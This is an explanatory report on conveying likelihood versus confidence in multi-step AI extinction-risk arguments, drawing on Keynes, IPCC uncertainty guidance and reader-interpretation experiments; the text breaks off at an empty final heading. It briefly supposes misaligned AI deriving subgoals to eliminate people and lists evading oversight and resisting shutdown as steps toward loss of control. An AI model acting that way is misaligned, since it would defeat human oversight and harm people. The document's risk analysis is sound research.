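# Communicating confidence and likelihood in multi-step AI risk arguments to non-specialist decision-makers

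## What do likelihood and confidence mean?

Some researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could cause a catastrophe, possibly the end of humanity, and they often express the risk as a percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Someone who has to act on that sentence needs to know how probable the outcome is and how good the basis for that estimate is. Hubinger gave a probability, but a reader cannot tell from his sentence whether it came from a detailed calculation or a hunch.

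Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton fears that a system built to achieve whatever goal people give it may derive its own subgoals, and that one of these could lead it to get rid of people, as Ma reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026).

Public argument about these percentages tends to confuse how likely an outcome is with how well supported the estimate is. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years as irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Calling the predictions unscientific is a criticism of their basis, and Hinton partly agrees with it. He has put the danger at 10–20%, yet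 he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The two men disagree widely about how worried to be, but less than it appears about how solid the numbers are.

The people who must judge such claims are mostly not specialists. "Decision-makers" here means people with authority over policy or spending who are not expert in AI or probability, such as ministers, legislators, officials and company board members. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026. A month later he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Governments have to decide whether to impose binding rules on the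 pace of development, and boards have to decide whether to pause a training run and what to tell investors about the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of disaster. Outsiders therefore take the figure as a measured risk when it partly reflects how little the insiders know.

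### Two ways to arrive at 50%

Likelihood is the probability that an event happens or that a claim is true. (Statisticians also use the word for the probability of some data given a hypothesis.) People can express a likelihood as a number, a range or words, but words can be very vague. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, as Semafor reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), and a listener could take that to mean 2% or 40%. The UN's climate panel avoids this ambiguity by assigning a numerical range to words such as "likely".

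A likelihood also has to refer to a clearly defined event. AI researchers call their estimate of catastrophe "p(doom)", but some mean literal extinction, as Axios points out, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both estimate 20% may therefore be forecasting different events.

Confidence is a judgement of how sound the basis for a finding is, given the evidence and the agreement among experts. It is not a probability. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser make much the same distinction in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, where they define confidence as the degree to which analysts believe they have a sound basis for assessing uncertainty.

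Two estimates can give the same likelihood but deserve different levels of confidence. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, and the coin's symmetry, a very long record of tosses and general agreement all support that number. Now suppose two teams you know nothing about are playing a sport with no draws. You would also give the first team a 50% chance of winning, but only because you have no reason to favour either side. You would therefore revise this estimate more readily in response to new evidence. Learning that the first team had lost its last nine matches would lower your estimate a lot, while learning that the coin had just come up tails three times would leave you at 50%.

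Likelihood can also vary while the basis for it stays the same. A card drawn from a well-shuffled pack has a one in two chance of being black, a one in four chance of being a diamond and a one in thirteen chance of being an ace, and as Friedman and Zeckhauser observe, the reasoning behind all three estimates is equally reliable. They also give a medical example, which is closer to the small probabilities in arguments about catastrophe. A doctor may tell a patient that she very probably does not have a rare disease simply because few people have it. Another doctor, who has run many tests for the disease on this patient, may also give it a low likelihood, but on far better grounds.

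In classical decision theory, confidence in a probability should not affect a decision-maker's choice, at least for a single bet. A ticket that pays £100 if the coin lands heads and a ticket that pays £100 if the first team wins both have an expected value of £50, so under this theory a buyer should not care which one she holds. Many people prefer the coin ticket, and according to Friedman and Zeckhauser, most decision theorists regard that preference as a mistake.

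Confidence can matter for two reasons even when the likelihood is the same. First, many people think it wrong for a government to impose harm or cost on others without concrete justification, and a bare hunch is a poor justification even when the hunch is 50%. Second, low confidence can be a reason to wait for more information. An hour's reading about the two teams in the football match might move the estimate enough to change the bet, while studying the coin would not. But waiting does not always help when evidence is weak. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030, where any estimate is highly speculative but further study would probably not shift it much in time. In an AI risk argument, further study may shift the estimates for some steps in time, but not for others.

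### Keynes and the weight of evidence

The distinction is usually traced to a chapter of the economist John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his account, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its "weight" depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Metaphorically, Keynes wrote, probability measures the difference between the two sides of the evidence, and weight measures their sum. If all reports are equally strong, two for a claim and two against it leave the same even balance as two hundred for and two hundred against, but the second case has a hundred times as much evidence.

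Keynes wrote of the weight of "arguments". Later writers often say "weight of evidence", which can confuse readers because, as Peden (2018) notes, lawyers use that phrase for the balance of evidence on guilt or innocence. Keynes wanted to keep weight separate from that balance.

His own illustration used balls drawn from an urn. In one case we know that the urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls. In the other we know nothing about the proportions. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but the first conclusion has more weight. Hill (2019) gives a sharper version with two urns of 100 balls each, where each ball is returned after it is drawn. From one urn you have seen two draws, one of them black. From the other you have seen a million draws, half of them black. For both urns, your best estimate of the probability that the next ball is black is 50%.

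Suppose the next ten draws from each urn are all black. If you began by treating every possible mix of colours as equally probable, your estimate for the first urn should rise from 50% to about 86%, while your estimate for the second should stay at almost exactly 50%. Both estimates were 50% before these draws, so a record of the numbers alone would not have shown which one was more likely to change with new evidence.

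Keynes pointed out that the weight behind a claim always equals the weight behind its denial, because evidence that helps settle whether something is true helps equally to settle whether it is false. So if the basis for "a 10% chance of extinction" is thin, the basis for "a 90% chance of no extinction" is just as thin. Poor evidence therefore does not imply that the danger is small, although a minister may take it that way. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that Keynes returned to the point in his *General Theory*, where he added a footnote to explain that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

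He was less sure of the idea of weight than its later use might suggest. We can rank two arguments by weight when they share a conclusion and one uses all of the other's evidence plus more. When the conclusions differ or the evidence does not overlap, he thought comparison was often impossible. He accepted that it seems plausible to consider weight when choosing what to do, but he struggled to find a clear example and doubted that the theory had much practical significance. He also could not find a principle for when to stop collecting evidence and act. His notion is narrower than confidence as climate assessors use the term, because they count agreement among experts as well as evidence.

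### Other things people mean by "confidence"

"Confidence" also has several everyday and technical senses that are easily confused with this one. The most technical is the statistician's confidence interval. A pollster who interviews a random sample of 1,000 voters and finds 50% support for a candidate can report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 53%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. But they account only for chance differences between random samples. If the pollster reached only people who answer calls from strangers, the interval would be just as narrow, even though the evidence behind it would be much weaker.

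Keynes also pointed out that the margin of error, which he called "probable error", can grow even as the weight grows. Suppose a quantity may be any whole number from 5 to 9, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. We now know more, but the remaining possibilities may be more spread out around our best guess.

People can also gain agreement by being vague. Almost anyone will accept a wide enough range, but a legislator will learn almost nothing from it. Hinton has said that the chance of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that nearly all experts can agree on that. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he again called his narrower figure of 10–20% a "wild guess".

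A speaker's feeling of certainty is not evidence about AI. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but a listener still has to ask what supports the belief. The same question applies to a very high likelihood, such as the 99.99% chance of doom given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, according to Axios.

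In ordinary speech, "I am confident that the bill will pass" usually means that it probably will, which is a statement of likelihood. An official who hears "we have low confidence that the system is dangerous" could reasonably take it to mean "it is probably safe", when the speaker meant "we have little evidence".

Writers still disagree about whether high confidence in an estimate means that the estimate is more likely to be right. Keynes argued that it does not, because a probability reflects what the evidence supports, and 50% can be the correct reading of scant or plentiful evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser are more willing to assign probabilities to probabilities. They describe confidence through the credibility an analyst gives to each possible estimate from 0% to 100%, but they do not go so far as to say that analysts should report confidence in numbers.

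### Arguments with several steps

Most arguments for catastrophic AI risk have several steps, and the likelihood of the conclusion depends on how those steps combine. We combine them using conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For example, the probability that a random adult is over 1.9 metres tall is small, but it is large given that the adult plays professional basketball.

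For three steps A, B and C, the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Take an example with invented numbers. Let A be that by 2040 developers build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all work, and give it 80%. Let B be that at least one of those systems is misaligned, with a probability of 50% given A. Let C be that people permanently lose control of a misaligned system of this kind, with a probability of 25% given A and B. Then:

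0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.10

It may help to picture 100 equally probable futures. In 80 of them, developers build the systems. In 40 of those 80, at least one system is misaligned. In 10 of those 40, people lose control, which is 10 of the original 100 futures.

The formula uses the probability of each step given that the earlier steps happen. In this example, B cannot happen without A, or C without B, so the stand-alone probability of B is 40% and that of C is 10%. Multiplying the stand-alone probabilities (80%, 40% and 10%) would give 3.2%, less than a third of the correct 10%, because it counts doubts about the earlier steps more than once. Multiplying stand-alone probabilities is safe only when the steps are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the probability of another.

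The chain rule combines likelihoods. There is no equivalent rule for confidence, which is a judgement rather than a quantity to multiply. An assessor might have years of data behind the 80% and almost none behind the 25%, and a reader who sees only the final 10% cannot know that. *My P(doom) Is 17.42%*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much a total can change even when it is stated to two decimal places. Its author had earlier assigned probabilities to 11 claims, combined them into a risk of about 37.5%, found that far too high, and reduced it to 3.38% to account for possible biases. A year later, the author decided that the method of reduction had been completely wrong and also revised some of the 11 probabilities.

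An argument whose conclusion needs every step to be true is conjunctive. The three-step example is one, and so is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's much-discussed argument about power-seeking AI. The total can never exceed the probability of the least probable step, and each further necessary step lowers it or leaves it unchanged. A disjunctive argument has a conclusion that follows if any one of several routes occurs. Axios reports that experts generally worry about two broad routes to catastrophe: people turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or people lose control of it. For two routes M and L the rule is:

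P(M or L) = P(M) + P(L) − P(M and L)

Subtracting the probability that both happen avoids counting those futures twice. If misuse has a probability of 5% and loss of control 10%, the probability of at least one is 15% if they never happen together, 14.5% if they are independent, and 10% if misuse happens only in futures where loss of control also happens.

Real arguments usually combine conjunctive and disjunctive forms. Loss of control is one route in a disjunctive argument, but Axios lists several abilities that AI would have to improve for it to happen, including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Both sides of the debate can therefore change the total without changing any single estimate. A sceptic can lower it by splitting a route into more necessary steps and giving each a probability somewhat below 100%, and an advocate can raise it by naming more routes.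 A decision-maker who receives only the final percentage can't tell which of these methods was used.

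## How do climate assessments keep confidence and likelihood apart?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for its 195 member governments, has spent more than twenty years working out how to tell governments both how probable an outcome is and how well scientists understand it. Volunteer experts write its main reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II), and ways to limit climate change (Working Group III). Governments then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, and far more people read that summary than the chapters behind it.

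The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to rate the evidence and agreement behind a finding, then decide how much confidence it deserves, and only then consider giving a likelihood.

### Rating a finding

Suppose a chapter team wants to report that heavy rain has become more frequent in some region. The team rates the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust" based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Theory, measurements, models and expert judgement all count as evidence, which is usually most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion. Consistency is not enough by itself, because ten papers that rely on the same faulty rain gauges will agree with one another and still be poor evidence.

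The team then rates agreement across the scientific community, rather than within the team, as "low", "medium" or "high".

The ratings for evidence and agreement form a three-by-three grid, and confidence rises from the corner with limited evidence and low agreement to the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. The grid does not assign a fixed level to each cell, so two careful teams could choose different levels for "medium evidence, high agreement". In the weakest corner, authors should report "limited evidence, low agreement" without a confidence level. They should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them.

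Authors must also write a "traceable account" in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member write down their own assessment before discussion starts.

If the evidence supports a probability, the team can then use one of seven calibrated terms:

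| Term | Probability band |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some bands sit inside others, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the most informative wording. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Authors who know enough to give an exact range, such as 90–95%, should give that instead of a term. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. The phrase would fit the fair coin in the earlier examples, but not the match between two unknown teams.

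Mastrandrea and colleagues also give six criteria, lettered A to F, that match the wording to what scientists know about a quantity:

| Criterion | What scientists know | What authors report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Very little: the quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| B | Whether it is positive or negative, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
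| C | Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| D | A range for it | A likelihood or probability for that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

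Authors should not treat confidence as a probability. "High confidence" does not mean 80%, and a team can have very high confidence that an outcome has only a 5% chance of happening. Similarly, a doctor who has run many tests for a rare disease can be very confident that the patient's chance of having it is low.

IPCC reports normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, so a reader who sees "very likely" on its own is meant to infer at least high confidence. The note's drafters later accepted that a team could sometimes give a likelihood with lower confidence, if it stated that confidence beside it. Many AI risk figures would not meet this standard. Hinton calls his 10–20% a wild guess, and an IPCC author who felt that way about a number would have to omit it or put "low confidence" next to it.

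This requirement can conflict with the note's advice on extreme outcomes. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report improbable outcomes that would be very large, long-lasting or irreversible, because risk depends on consequences as well as probability. But evidence about rare or unprecedented events is often thin, so a team that applies the confidence requirement strictly may give no number for the outcomes that worry a government most.

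Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to rate a finding separately from the findings it depends on. Authors may know little about whether an ice sheet will collapse but a great deal about what the collapse would do to coastal cities, and a single rating for the whole sequence would hide that difference. Multi-step AI risk arguments consist almost entirely of findings that depend on other findings. Mastrandrea and colleagues offer no method for combining the separate ratings, so readers who want an overall verdict have to form their own.

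### The collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and cold water back south at depth. Scientists think its collapse this century is improbable but would be very damaging. The IPCC has changed its wording on the subject several times.

In its Third Assessment Report, in 2001, the IPCC used neither the confidence scale nor the likelihood scale for a shutdown of the ocean's overturning circulation. It reported that the models showed no complete shutdown by 2100, but that one could happen later if the warming influence was strong enough for long enough. In 2007 it judged a large abrupt change during the century "very unlikely" (a probability below 10%). It used the same term for a collapse in the Fifth Assessment Report of 2013. The summary gave no confidence level, so under the new rules readers should have inferred that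 confidence was high or very high. For the period after 2100, the IPCC had low confidence in any projection and could not exclude a collapse.

The IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean and the frozen parts of the planet again rated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", this time with medium confidence. It rated a collapse by 2300 "about as likely as not" if emissions stay high, also with medium confidence. In its Sixth Assessment Report, in 2021, the IPCC gave no likelihood and instead expressed medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100.

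Caution grew because most of the climate models leave out meltwater from the Greenland ice sheet, which could weaken the circulation, and because some researchers suspect that the models make the circulation too stable.

The change between 2013 and 2019 shows why two scales are useful. The IPCC kept the probability at 0–10% but lowered its confidence in that estimate. With only a probability scale, it would have had to either repeat its old wording, which would have concealed the new doubts, or raise the probability, which would have suggested new evidence that a collapse was coming.

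The 2021 wording is harder to use. It follows the rule that authors should not normally give a likelihood when their confidence is only medium, but it drops the 10% upper limit. Medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse is compatible with a 3% or a 30% chance of collapse, and the difference matters to an official who has to plan for it. The same summary does clearly rate the consequences separately. The IPCC judged that a collapse, if it occurred, would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather and rainfall. Readers can therefore tell that scientists are surer about the consequences of a collapse than about whether one will happen.

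### Why the panel adopted two scales

An official could easily take "medium confidence" to mean even odds, which would once have been correct. The IPCC's 2005 guidance defined medium confidence as about a 5 in 10 chance of being right, high confidence as about 8 in 10, and very high confidence as at least 9 in 10.

In the IPCC's first two assessments, in the 1990s, chapter teams described uncertainty however they chose. The first common guidance, issued in 2000, included verbal descriptions of evidence and agreement and a confidence scale with probabilities attached, on which "very high confidence" meant 95% or more. Working Group II adopted the confidence scale. Working Group I, which had plenty of statistics and model runs, devised a separate likelihood scale, and Working Group III used no calibrated terms.

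The 2005 guidance tried to separate the two scales by using confidence for whether an analysis or statement was correct and likelihood for whether an outcome would occur. But both scales still had numbers, and it is hard to see much difference between an 8 in 10 chance that the statement "the glacier will melt" is correct and an 80% chance that the glacier will melt. In its 2007 summary, Working Group II wrote that human-caused warming had "likely" had a discernible influence on many physical and biological systems, then made nearly the same claim with "high confidence".

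In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It criticised authors for attaching high confidence to statements too vague to refute easily. People can agree on a very wide range for the same reason. The council recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes, and give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. In response, the IPCC kept the five confidence terms, removed the numbers, and made evidence and agreement the basis for every key finding, according to its *Annex A*, in which the working groups' co-chairs compare the old and new rules.

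Separating confidence from likelihood solved a practical problem as well as a conceptual one, because physical scientists could often calculate probabilities but people assessing policy and human behaviour often could not. All of them could rate their confidence on a scale without numbers, and those with the evidence could also give a likelihood.

### What authors do with the rules

IPCC authors have since come to rely heavily on confidence terms. The summaries of the 2007 assessment averaged 4.3 calibrated terms per page, while the summaries of the 2019 special reports on land and on the ocean had about 11. Confidence terms made up 93.6% of the calibrated language in the land summary and 98.5% in the ocean summary, so both contained few likelihood terms.

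Some of this reflects who was writing and what literature they were assessing. Most authors with experience of earlier assessments came from outside Working Group I, and much of the literature on land use and adaptation does not produce probabilities. Similarly, in the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter had 42% of the report's Working Group I authors and 71% of its likelihood terms.

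Summaries also tend to leave out weak findings. Terms that signal low certainty are fairly common in the chapters of the special reports but rare in their summaries. In interviews about the two 2019 reports, 12 authors and two members of the IPCC's elected scientific leadership supported the idea that summaries should mostly present the most robust knowledge. Space is short, and one author thought governments could reasonably ask why the IPCC was telling them things in which it had low confidence. Leaving out weak findings may be sensible for most subjects, but it also means that a minister who reads only the summary may never learn of a possible catastrophe for which the evidence is poor.

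Critics have also complained that the assessments are too cautious. *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) counts the qualifiers in the physical-science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report and finds mostly terms of intermediate certainty, although one might expect extreme ones given how strongly scientists agree about human influence on the climate. The count is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out findings stated without qualifiers. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as plain fact when the support is overwhelming, as the IPCC did in 2007 when it called warming "unequivocal".

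The interviewed authors also understood the scales differently from one another. Most saw a likelihood as the result of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence as their own judgment of whether to believe that result. At least one thought "very confident" and "very likely" expressed about the same degree of trust, a confusion the 2010 reform was meant to end. They disagreed about whether to print both ratings on the same finding, and one felt strongly that printing both would confuse writers and readers. A team working on glaciers avoided likelihoods and gave its projections medium confidence because the 100-year models were fairly simple, but a member admitted it had not done this consistently.

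Much of the inconsistency has mundane causes. Authors do this work on evenings and weekends alongside their normal jobs, and some teams wrote their text first and added the calibrated terms later. Authors also seem to use calibrated words in their everyday sense at times. For example, the statement in a chapter of the land report that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary" apparently doesn't express a probability. In 2017, three of the note's drafters proposed that the IPCC replace the confidence scale with five levels of "scientific understanding", which would remove the word "confidence" that people keep mistaking for a probability.

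### Two kinds of probability behind "likely"

The numbers on the likelihood scale do not all mean the same thing. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) argues that the IPCC bases its likelihoods on two different kinds of statistics and sometimes merges them.

One kind is classical statistics, which produced the pollster's confidence interval in the previous section. The interval's percentage describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value, not the chance that this particular interval does. Bayesian statistics gives that chance. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability for each possible value, revises those probabilities using the data, and reports an interval that contains 90% of the revised probability.

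In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC judged that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. Dethier traces this judgment to two studies that used classical statistics, whose 90% intervals both fit inside that range. Those intervals alone would have justified "very likely", but the IPCC chose the weaker term because the studies left out some sources of uncertainty. The IPCC relied on Bayesian studies instead for the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide.

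The IPCC later combined Bayesian and classical ranges. For the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019, a Bayesian analysis by Ribes and colleagues gave 0.89–1.17°C, and a classical one by Gillett and colleagues gave 0.92–1.30°C. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered these two ranges and a third study's, and called the result, 0.8–1.3°C, "likely". Here, "likely" is neither a classical confidence level nor a Bayesian probability.

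Dethier himself argues that an IPCC likelihood is a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to the best method available. Such scores are useful for comparing studies that use different methods. But he warns that they should be put directly into a decision matrix, a table that weighs each option by the probabilities of its outcomes, only with extreme care. The chain rule needs the same care because it multiplies probabilities of events, and a classical confidence level is not the probability of an event.

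Mixing different kinds of probability is probably a worse problem for climate science than for AI risk. Estimates for the steps of an AI risk argument are mostly people's judgements of how probable each step is, so they are at least the same kind of probability, but the evidence behind them is weak.

Dethier also offers a sensible way to decide which scale should reflect a doubt. He suggests that authors lower a claim's likelihood if they are reasonably sure that an omitted factor would weaken the support for it, and lower their confidence if they cannot tell which way the factor would affect the result. He does not expect every IPCC finding to fit this pattern, because authors differ so much in how they relate the two scales.

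### The Seventh Assessment Report

The IPCC kept the 2010 note unchanged for its Sixth Assessment Report so that readers could compare the new findings with the old ones. It has discussed improvements for the Seventh. The IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025) included a workshop on methods of assessment, partly to find out how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments. The drafting group wanted to hold it in October 2025, before authors first met, because new procedures had proved harder to apply once work had begun.

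The workshop took place in Reading in February 2026. In *Background material*, a briefing for participants that the IPCC has not endorsed, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2010 note as the source of the rules for confidence. They suggest that the note could draw on GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate evidence. GRADE is much more specific than asking a team whether its evidence is "medium", because assessors typically check for five named problems: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias.

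Any replacement for the 2010 scales would now come late in the preparation of the Seventh Assessment Report. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of Working Group I's first draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026, and the final part of the report is due by late 2029. The scales will therefore probably still be in use nearly twenty years after they were introduced.

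## How do readers interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely"?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, but the word is useful to a government only if readers understand it that way. Psychologists have tested this by showing people sentences from official reports and asking what probability the authors meant. In the main climate experiments, most answers fell outside the IPCC's range when the sentence contained only the word. Printing the range beside the word helped, but in the largest experiment about 60% of answers still fell outside it.

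### Readers pull the terms towards 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 people through a University of Illinois newsletter to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors intended, and gave the lowest and highest values the authors might have had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, and some could also open the IPCC's table of terms. Others saw a probability range printed in the sentence, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one within it.

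These were the median best estimates:

| Term | IPCC band | No band in the sentence | Band in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

When participants saw no numerical ranges, their median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants read "very likely" as less than 70%, which is below the IPCC's range for that term. Printing the ranges reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside them from 53% to 41%.

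Double negatives in the test sentences may have caused some of the confusion, but probably not all of it. To get enough negative terms, the researchers rewrote four sentences, producing wording such as "very unlikely that" heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and one of the "very unlikely" sentences was an IPCC statement about an abrupt change in the Atlantic circulation that contained no double negative.

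Participants also gave narrower ranges when the printed band was narrower. The typical range was 23 percentage points wide among those who saw the IPCC's full band for "very likely" and 11 points wide among those who saw a narrower band. Authors whose evidence supports a narrower range than the standard band can therefore tell readers so by printing that range.

The same team repeated the comparison in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans, and the results were worse. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 21% of best estimates fell in the right band when participants saw just the words, 19% when they also had the table, and 30% when the sentence included the band. The average estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were only 10 percentage points apart, at 54% and 44%.

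The 2014 study was much larger, with nearly 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences. One group could consult the IPCC's table, and the other saw each term's probability band in the sentence itself. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, told the IPCC that every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

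Printing the band raised the share of estimates that fell inside it from 27% to 40%. The share rose most for the extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". For the two milder terms, it rose from about 37% to between 43% and 48%. The table alone made little difference, probably because participants opened it only about one time in eight.

Budescu also thinks the IPCC should change the bands, because its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than ordinary usage. He and his colleagues asked Americans what the words meant to them in daily life, derived new bands from the answers, and checked those against the Australian and British responses to the IPCC sentences. About 40% of the estimates fell in the new bands, compared with 26% in the IPCC's. That gain is about as large as the one from printing the official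 bands. But "very likely" in a new report would no longer mean what it meant in the old ones.

### British and Chinese readers

People can also read a different probability into a word once it is translated. In *Lost in translation*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) gave the IPCC's seven likelihood terms to 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong, China. They then repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan. Participants saw each term without a climate event attached and gave one number for its probability.

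In both Chinese samples, the median for "likely" was 50% and for "very likely" 70%. The British students were closer to the IPCC's bands, but only two of the 110 matched all seven. 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students gave numbers that put the seven terms in the order the IPCC intended.

The researchers also found that the Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report had mistranslated "unlikely" with a phrase that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students put the phrase's probability at zero. English can mislead too, as when one woman in Hyde Park said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive. Any international assessment of AI would face both problems if it relied on words, while "10%" means the same thing in Chinese and English.

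### One word, two official bands

Even a reader who has memorised the IPCC's scale can go wrong, because other institutions define the same words differently. US intelligence analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.) The directive also has rules for stating confidence, but its likelihood terms compare with the IPCC's as follows:

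| IPCC term | IPCC band | ICD 203 term | ICD 203 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

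An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% probability "likely" and one with a 40% probability "unlikely", while a climate assessor would call both "about as likely as not". Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" on the American scale and "unlikely" on the IPCC's. A national security official and an environment official could therefore read the same sentence about AI, each correctly apply the definition they know, and come away with different probabilities.

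Wintle and colleagues tested the American terms on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the authors meant. The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the directive defines it as 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined 19, an overlap of 53%.

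| How participants saw the bands | Average overlap | Best estimates in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared when the mouse was over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the participants with the linked table opened it, and they consulted it for an average of two of the eight statements. Even among these participants, the overlap was only 44%. Readers who check a table once do not seem to apply its numbers on later pages, which is a problem for any report that defines its terms in an introduction.

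These readers did much better than those in the climate studies. Their best estimates fell in the printed band 82% of the time, compared with 40% in 2014. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the American bands are less confusing because they do not overlap. A reader of an IPCC report could reasonably but wrongly assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" starts. The participants may also have been unusually attentive, because they had signed up in advance to hear about a research project.

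Readers did not pull every term towards 50%. Their average best estimates for "likely" (73%) and "unlikely" (29%) were both further from 50% than the midpoints of the American bands. Both estimates also fall within the IPCC's bands. The pull towards 50% therefore depends partly on how an institution defines its bands.

### Words, numbers or both

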